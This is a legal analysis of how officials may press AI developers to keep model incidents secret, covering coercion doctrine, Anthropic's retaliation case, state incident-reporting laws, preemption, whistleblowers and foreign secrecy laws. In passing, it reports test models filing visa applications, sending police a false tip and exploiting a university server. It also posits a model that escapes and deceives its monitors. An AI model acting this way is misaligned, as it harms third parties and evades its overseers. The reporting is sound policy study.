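Officials may try to persuade a company to stay silent but may not coerce it, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, notices listing publications the commission considered unsuitable for young people. In the notices, the commission thanked the company in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what Silverstein had done about the books, and the company stopped selling them. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Court held that it had set up a system of informal censorship without any of the safeguards the Constitution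 requires.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion, which means that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat.

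Lower courts had developed four factors for distinguishing persuasion from coercion, and the Supreme Court found them helpful. No single factor decides a case.

| Factor | Points towards persuasion | Points towards coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | An explanation of the danger and a request for help | A demand, or repeated calls with a deadline |
| The official's power | No direct power over the company | Power to investigate, fine or delay it |
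| The company's reaction | It weighed the request and felt free to refuse | It complied because it feared reprisal |
| Consequences | The official mentions only the harm publication might do | The official links the company's answer to a penalty or favour |

The Ninth Circuit used these factors in *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), after Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon in a letter to stop promoting a book that she said spread falsehoods about Covid-19. The letter was strongly worded, but the court found no coercion because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon and Warren had not threatened to do so.

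Even a clear case of coercion can be hard to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removals or would probably cause more.

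An AI developer that wanted to publish could establish standing much more easily, because it would be under pressure itself. Customers or researchers who wanted to read its report would face the same problem as the *Murthy* plaintiffs. They could not easily prove that the developer would have spoken if the official had never contacted it, because it may have wanted to hide an embarrassing incident anyway.

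The developer probably could not recover damages from a federal official either. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. In 2025, an appeals court dismissed the damages claim even against Vullo, a state official, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer would therefore normally ask for an injunction, which would require showing that the pressure was likely to continue.

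### Anthropic's retaliation case

The leading case on government pressure against an AI developer concerns Anthropic, which spoke out about a contract with the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War). The department wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be labelled a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of compelling its services under the Defense Production Act.

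Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic sued in California over one and in the D.C. Circuit over the other.

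Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking the measures while the case continued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out her reasoning. To show retaliation, Anthropic needed evidence that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. Lin relied heavily on officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and an internal memo complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

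The government argued that refusing a contract term was conduct, not speech, and that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the term. Lin answered that the government instead had to prove it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had never spoken publicly. She thought a department with only a contract dispute would presumably have stopped using Claude. She also pointed out that the department had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for about a year without calling the company a risk.

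At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's statement about contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Yet over 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and within days deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. The other measures contributed, so these figures do not measure the effect of the statement alone. But a company that watched these events would have good reason to take an official's displeasure seriously, even if no statute backed it.

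On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the undisputed evidence showed unlawful retaliation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government had asked her to use the balancing test from cases about public employees and contractors, such as *Umbehr*. She held that the test did not apply and that Anthropic would win even if it did.

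The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The majority also read the statute to cover suppliers with no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

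Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the department had announced its conclusion before supplying its reasons, and that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. The court had not decided two days later, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected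 it to take the case. For now, Lin's permanent injunction and the second designation are both in force.

The split matters to a developer that refuses to sign a nondisclosure clause. On the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, an agency could say that it excluded the developer for rejecting a contract term, not for its speech. The developer could reply that the clause itself restricts speech, so the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions applies to it more directly. That argument was less available to Anthropic, and no known court has considered it for an AI contract.

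### A request while a model awaits review

Suppose an official asks the developer in the test case not to publish its incident report while the government reviews the developer's next model. If the official only explains that the flaw is unpatched and asks for a three-week delay, this is persuasion, and a responsible developer might well agree. If the official adds that the review "will go more smoothly" without bad publicity, the request looks much more like the offer in *Vullo*.

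Most real requests would fall between these two. The official's power would then be important, and the agency would argue that its official had none because the framework is voluntary. The developer would point to June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order that promised a voluntary system. The Center for American Progress calls those controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

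Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed, but it announced that it was acting at the government's request, and Altman publicly called this "bad news". The request therefore limited the release without silencing the company. The episode is weak evidence of coercion, since OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate while no settled rules existed.

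The best evidence of coercion would be a record of the official's words, together with internal messages showing that the developer had planned to publish but stopped because it feared what would happen to its model. A court would want more than timing and a tense political climate. The developer could also ask the official to confirm in writing that the review does not depend on how it answers the request. If the official confirmed this, the developer could publish with less fear of reprisal. If the official refused, the refusal would help the developer prove coercion.

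## What happens when a secrecy order conflicts with a duty to report?

State law may require a developer to report an incident that a federal secrecy order covers. If the order is valid and the developer cannot obey both, it must obey the order, because federal law overrides state law. An order without statutory authority probably cannot override the state duty. Such conflicts should be uncommon, because state AI laws cover only very serious incidents and require a short confidential report to an agency, which an order against publication does not forbid. These conclusions are inferences, since no known court decision deals with such a conflict over an AI incident.

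### The state reporting laws

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September 2026. Three states have passed laws that require some disclosure from developers of the largest models. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53.

| Law | In force | Usual deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who receives the usual report |
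|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The source for the law's 24-hour limit is an online encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

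All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". In California, the term covers four situations:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

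A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The break-in in the test case would probably not meet this definition by itself, because a model that enters one company's system and hurts nobody is unlikely to cause damage on that scale. The developer might have to report the incident if the model hid its escape from the people monitoring it and that deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. A secrecy order about a serious but not catastrophic incident might therefore not conflict with any state AI law.

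### Telling an agency, the public or the victim

Critical safety incident reports go to state officials, and California exempts them from its public records law, so the public does not see them. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" any risk to national security, public safety or trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, contains a similar exemption and postpones the first public summary until January 2029.

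The report can be brief. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's form has the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer could complete either form without including exploit code or naming the victim.

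SB 53 requires developers to publish some information, mainly about dangerous model behaviour. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may remove details to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, or to comply with federal or state law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore remove details covered by a valid secrecy order. This exception does not apply to the confidential incident report, and SB 53 contains no separate national security exception to the duty to file one.

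SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the company whose system its model entered. Data-breach laws come closer to requiring notice, since all 50 states make companies notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, according to CNA. In the test case, that duty would fall mainly on the victim, which cannot warn its customers about a break-in it has not discovered. An order that stopped the developer from telling the victim could therefore prevent the victim from giving the notice state law requires. Many breach laws, including California's, already let companies delay a notice that would impede a criminal investigation, and a federal rule allows a similar delay in telling investors.

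A developer that must stay silent should still avoid false statements. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A secrecy order might justify declining to comment, but none of the secrecy laws an agency might use authorises a company to say that a test went well when it did not.

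### The White House demand of October 2026

In October 2026 the federal government publicly demanded more disclosure from AI developers. Anthropic had told the State Department on 8 October that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that an official said the model had not compromised any government system. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications to 2025, while MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the New York Times, dates all 20 to 2026.

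Anthropic published a report on this and similar behaviour the next day. In one case, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while producing example content for a test. The department's spam filter caught the tip on 18 July. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the city on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable". In another case, after a university's public analysis tool returned an error, a different model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there.

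Anthropic considered these incidents much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company left most of the organisations unnamed, partly because some had asked it to. It did not need a government order to keep those names out of the report.

Later that day the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had created on 4 October, told AI companies that they must notify affected parties and fix any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the group said. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

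The legal basis for this demand is unclear. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, and press accounts mention no statute behind it. Under *Youngstown*, a White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. The Biden administration's 2024 reporting rule, by contrast, relied on the Defense Production Act, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the accord that six companies had signed with Trump in September is voluntary.

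The task force's later actions also suggest that it had not yet created a binding rule. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. One of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, still had to build the reporting system. Two days after the meeting, Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

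Scott Kupor, another vice chair, expects to rely on existing criminal and civil laws, with help from the Justice Department and other enforcement agencies. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reported that legal experts consider relying on those laws difficult because lawmakers did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws for AI models. A company might still comply because the agencies that would bring such cases can investigate it for other reasons.

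Whatever its legal force, the demand favours disclosure, and it would be awkward for an agency that wanted the developer in the test case to hide the break-in from the victim. The developer could show a judge that the White House had told companies to notify affected parties, and ask why this incident was different. But the demand would help the public less, because a developer could notify the government and the victim without publishing anything.

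### When a federal order overrides state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace, or preempt, a state law by saying so in a statute. A state law also gives way if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or if the state law seriously obstructs what Congress intended. A developer under a valid federal order to tell nobody about an incident cannot also report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state duty would yield. The California Legislature wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

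An agency's secrecy order can override a state reporting duty only if Congress has given the agency authority to do so. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission tried to override state rules on how phone companies depreciated their equipment. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot displace state law unless Congress gives it that power. If an agency silenced a developer without statutory authority, its order would therefore probably neither bind the developer nor excuse it from reporting to the state.

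The agency's best answer is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also involved a California disclosure law. To help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims, the state required insurers to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The federal government had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary process. The Supreme Court struck down the California law 5–4 because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, although no act of Congress expressly forbade it. An agency might argue that a report about an AI model's attack could similarly disrupt talks with another country.

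*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) weakened this argument. President George W. Bush had ordered state courts to comply with an international ruling about Mexican prisoners on death row, and the Supreme Court held that he needed authority from Congress to do that. Chief Justice John Roberts treated *Garamendi* as part of a narrow line of cases about agreements to settle claims with foreign governments. An order about a domestic AI incident would not involve such an agreement.

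The closest precedent on secrecy comes from litigation over the NSA's collection of phone records. After press reports about the programme in 2006, officials in several states demanded information from phone companies about their role, and the federal government sued to stop them. In 2007 Vaughn Walker, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to block the state investigations. In 2008 Congress passed a law that expressly barred states from investigating companies' alleged help to intelligence agencies or requiring companies to disclose it. Walker ruled for the federal government the following year. The government needed a clear statute to win, even though the dispute concerned help given to an intelligence agency.

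Even without federal preemption, California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A nondisclosure clause in an agreement to test a model might therefore excuse the developer from reporting an incident to the state, even if no statute would let the agency order the developer not to report it. The exception covers the whole Act, including its protection for employees. A court might limit the exception by finding that an unpaid agreement under the federal review framework is not a contract, or that a clause against publication does not strictly conflict with a confidential report.

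The federal government may also challenge the state laws. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, as an executive order had called for. A larger Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over that work and also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits about AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A lawsuit does not suspend a reporting duty unless a judge orders it, so developers should keep filing reports while the case continues.

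### The test case when both duties apply

Suppose the model in the test case deceived the developer's monitoring team, and the incident qualifies under all three state laws after January 2027. The developer would have 72 hours to report to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report to California. If the federal government tells it to say nothing, what it should do depends on the kind of instruction. The results below are inferences from the preemption cases and SB 53.

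| What the federal agency does | Effect on the state duties | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an informal request | None | Report on time and tell the agency it is doing so |
| Issues an order with no statute behind it | Probably none | Report on time if its lawyers are confident, or ask a court first |
| Validly forbids publishing technical details | None | File the short state reports without those details |
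| Validly forbids telling anyone | The duties yield for as long as the order lasts | Obey, and ask the agency or a judge to permit confidential state reports |
| Obtains a court order | The duties yield while it stands | Obey, even if the order seems wrong, and appeal |
| Relies on a nondisclosure clause in a contract | California's duty may yield if the two strictly conflict | Ask the agency to confirm that state reports are allowed |

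The developer should first ask the agency to identify the statute it is using and to state in writing whether the instruction covers confidential reports to state officials. If the agency only wants to keep attackers from learning about the flaw, it has little reason to object to a report that gives a date and a few plain sentences. It could reasonably worry that a state office would leak the report or pass it to legislators. The developer could address that concern by filing the minimum now and offering to amend the report later, which SB 53 allows.

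If the agency insists on complete silence, the developer will need a court ruling quickly. Even the procedure for national security letters gives the government 30 days to go to court, which is longer than any of the three state deadlines. The developer could ask for an emergency ruling under seal and keep a dated copy of the report it would have filed. If it then missed a deadline, the copy would help show that it had not used the order to hide an embarrassing failure.

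The penalties favour obeying the federal order. Only California's Attorney General can sue under the state law, for at most $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Several federal secrecy laws carry prison terms, and disobeying a judge can lead to heavy fines for contempt. A cautious company may therefore stay silent even when it doubts that the order is valid. A state that wants the report could reduce that risk by joining the lawsuit and arguing that the order has no effect on its law.

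A developer that sells its model abroad may also have duties to foreign regulators, such as those in the European Union. It cannot use American preemption law as a defence there.

### What employees may report

An engineer may want to report the incident even if her employer does not. Her protection depends on her job, what she reports and whom she tells.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may report a developer to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with power over the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish the employee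 for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Other employees in California must usually rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports about violations of law but not reports about dangers that break no law. Several current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out this limit in a 2024 open letter, after news that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their equity. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

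Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical company whose safety tests show that a model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, misrepresents the results and releases the model. When they wrote, it was doubtful whether an employee fired for reporting this could sue. SB 53 has since helped only in part, because tens of millions of dollars is far below the Act's $1 billion threshold. The employee might therefore have to show that the attacks could injure more than 50 people, perhaps by disabling a hospital or a power grid.

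Illinois included protections for employees who raise AI safety concerns. New York dropped such protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But New York's general labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal.

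All these laws restrict the employer, not the federal government. A valid secrecy order can bind the developer's staff as well as the company, as the one attached to a national security letter does. The engineer could then break the order by reporting to a state official. SB 53 would protect her job at most, and a valid federal order could override even that protection. An order might also weaken her claim that the developer broke the law by failing to report, because the developer would no longer have had a duty to report. She would still have a good argument if she reasonably believed the order was invalid.

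### Reporting classified information

An engineer with a security clearance cannot lawfully give classified information to a journalist, however serious the danger. She may be able to take it to Congress or to an inspector general, an official within an agency who investigates its misconduct.

Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" first goes to the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, after notifying the inspector general and following the agency's instructions for protecting the information.

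The procedure can fail if officials disagree about what counts as urgent. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it on time, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it only after the dispute became public. Officials could have the same disagreement over a complaint about an AI model, because an urgent concern must relate to an intelligence activity. A private laboratory's accident might not qualify, though the NSA's handling of its test results might.

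A separate law, 50 USC 3234, protects the staff of intelligence contractors from retaliation for lawful reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. The reports can concern violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection helps fill the gap left by 41 USC 4712, which excludes work for intelligence agencies. But Congress left enforcement to the president, and a laboratory that only lets the NSA test its model might not count as a contractor.

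Reporting to Congress can also make a matter public. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. A member who received a complaint about an AI incident would have the same protection for a speech about it in the Senate or the House, but the engineer who made the complaint would not.

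### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees a federal right to report. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in 2025 with three other Republicans and three Democrats, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, as well as reports about security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. Employees would not have to identify a broken law, and a company could not use a contract to take the right away.

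Bullock and Arnold support the bill, but they note that it covers only reports inside the company or to appropriate officials. An engineer who went to the press would have no protection, nor would one who reported a highly speculative danger. Excluding the press protects trade secrets, but it means the public would still depend on officials to pass on what they heard. Their account does not suggest that the bill would excuse an employee from a government secrecy order. To do that, Congress would have to write an exception for reports to inspectors general and congressional committees into any law that authorised such orders.

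Other bills, such as the AI Incident Reporting Act, would place the duty to report on companies themselves. A July bill backed by Lieu would require AI companies to report incidents and malfunctions to the government and to prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

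The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill to give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over dangerous models, raises the question of whether a federal system would replace the state ones. Obernolte led a failed attempt in 2025 to preempt state AI laws. If Congress preempted state reporting duties in the FRONTIER Act or another law, a secrecy order would no longer conflict with them, but the incident might then be reported only to the federal government.

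State law already allows a milder version of this arrangement. California can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's and it is intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer could then satisfy SB 53 without sending California a report. New York's office may also approve federal alternatives, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. That would spare developers duplicate paperwork, but it would also remove an independent recipient, which matters most when the federal agency receiving the report wants the incident kept secret.

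### The free-speech objection to compulsory reports

A developer can also argue that a duty to report violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Industry groups opposed the 2024 federal reporting rule for a practical reason, arguing that government review would slow innovation. The constitutional objection could do more to weaken state laws, especially in California.

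In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments would have stayed confidential, because it forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court had similarly struck down a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors in confidence.

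The duty to assess and describe catastrophic risks resembles the requirement in *NetChoice*, because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A developer could claim the state was forcing it to take a side. California would answer that SB 53 lets each large developer set its own thresholds and describe its own approach.

An incident report is easier to defend because it mostly contains facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the burden is not excessive. A confidential report to an emergency office is not advertising, so *Zauderer* may not apply directly. But a court would probably treat a demand for the date and a plain account of an event very differently from a demand for an opinion about the future of AI. The part most open to challenge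 is the explanation of why the event qualifies, since the developer may have to concede that its model made a catastrophe more likely.

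## How do other countries handle such secrecy?

Britain, the European Union, China and Australia all have laws that can make a company keep a secret, but only China has rules specifically restricting what people publish about software flaws. British and Australian secrecy duties mostly hide official demands for help with surveillance. EU law requires developers to tell regulators about serious incidents and leaves secrecy orders to the member states. No known court decision in any of these places concerns an order about an AI incident, so the last column of the table is inferred.

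| System | Main power to silence | Who reviews it | How long it lasts | Could it reach the test case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Secrecy attached to surveillance notices; court injunctions | A Judicial Commissioner and a tribunal for notices; a High Court judge for injunctions | No stated end for the secrecy of a notice; an injunction lasts until a judge lifts it | A notice hides little beyond itself; an injunction might cover the incident if lives were at risk |
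| European Union | National secrecy laws, not the EU AI Act | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights | Set by national law, but only while necessary | Probably the technical flaw for a short time; rarely the incident |
| China | Rules on software flaws; the state secrets law | Mainly the ministries that apply them | Until a fix exists for most details of a flaw; usually 10 to 30 years for state secrets, with extensions | Yes for the flaw; for the rest if officials treat it as a state secret |
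| Australia | Secrecy attached to requests and notices for technical help | Oversight bodies, and courts to a limited extent | No stated end for the secrecy | Mostly just the request or notice |

### Secret notices in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a technical capability notice to a company that carries or stores communications. The notice requires the company to be able to help with surveillance, for example by removing encryption it has applied to its customers' messages. Section 255(8) forbids the company and its staff to disclose "the existence or contents of the notice" without the Home Secretary's permission.

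A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice first. Under section 254, as reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight, the commissioner applies the principles of judicial review. This mainly means checking whether the minister acted lawfully and rationally, though the Act also requires careful attention to privacy. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners to decide.

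A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds new requirements, but section 255 sets no end date for the secrecy. The minister enforces the secrecy by asking a court for an injunction, and for some notices can seek one against a company abroad.

An AI company that stores its users' chats could probably be given a notice, because the Act defines communications services broadly. But the company could publish everything it knew about a model's escape, as long as it did not reveal the notice.

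The Home Secretary can also give a national security notice requiring an operator in the United Kingdom to take steps the minister considers necessary for national security. An official might argue that these steps include staying silent about a software flaw. That would strain the power, because the Act's own examples concern practical help for the intelligence services and in emergencies. A commissioner would also have to accept that silence was proportionate.

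### Apple's challenge

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice requiring access to encrypted data from users worldwide. Apple declined to comment. It then withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers but kept it available everywhere else, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

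Apple took the UK government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary asked the tribunal not to announce the hearing and to keep even the "bare details" of the case secret, including its existence and the names of the parties. Two judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). They called holding a hearing without the public's knowledge "a truly extraordinary step", but accepted that some exceptionally rare case might justify it.

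The result is surprising because the test strongly favoured the government. The judges had to accept the minister's view of the danger unless it was irrational or legally flawed in some other way, for instance by a serious error of logic. That standard looks at least as deferential as the one American judges apply to national security letters. Yet the tribunal found that publishing the bare details would not harm national security. By then newspapers around the world had reported the dispute and President Trump had discussed it in an interview, which probably weakened the minister's argument. The tribunal gave its reasons in a private judgment, so lawyers in later cases can cite the outcome but not the reasoning.

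Five members of the US Congress had also written to the tribunal, asking it to allow discussion of the alleged notice with Congress. The judges replied that they had no power to allow this and that it was a matter for the Home Secretary. A British notice may therefore prevent an American company from briefing US legislators. An American AI developer with British users could face the same problem.

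The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025, according to Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group that has brought its own case with Privacy International. Singh explains in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* that the government had reportedly dropped its first demand after American objections and later issued a narrower notice covering only British users. Apple filed a second complaint in 2026.

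The government still refused to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) heard argument on this in September, partly in public. It excluded the campaign groups from one private session and both Apple and the groups from another, and had its own barrister argue for whoever was absent. It gave judgment on 19 November, 21 months after the Washington Post published the story. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a note from chambers with barristers on both sides, indicates that the tribunal allowed at least some public confirmation.

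### The leak that Parliament did not know about

English judges can also impose secrecy by injunction, and in one case they hid a government mistake for nearly two years. In 2022 someone working for the Ministry of Defence released a dataset with the details of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban took power. It named 33,000 people, according to the Society of Editors' *Afghan data breach superinjunction an “extraordinary affront to open justice”, Society warns* (2025). Journalists at the Daily Mail and the broadcaster Global learned of the leak in 2023, and the ministry went to court.

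On 1 September 2023 the High Court granted a super-injunction, which barred anyone from publishing that the leak had happened or that the order existed (11KBW, 2025). It bound everyone, including people who had played no part in the case. The ministry argued that publicity would alert the Taliban to the dataset, and that they would then try to obtain it and use it to find and kill people.

The news organisations could not attend the most sensitive hearings. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argued for them there but could not freely discuss the secret evidence with them. This still gives a silenced party more help than a company gets when challenging an American national security letter. The High Court published an open version of one secret ruling, *MoD v Global Media and others* (2025), three months after the judge gave it.

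Mr Justice Chamberlain at first renewed the injunction, but in May 2024 he decided to end it. The Court of Appeal overruled him that summer, and the secrecy continued for another year. The new Labour government then asked Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, to reassess the danger. He concluded that the Taliban probably already had much of the information they would need and that appearing in the dataset was unlikely by itself to make someone a target.

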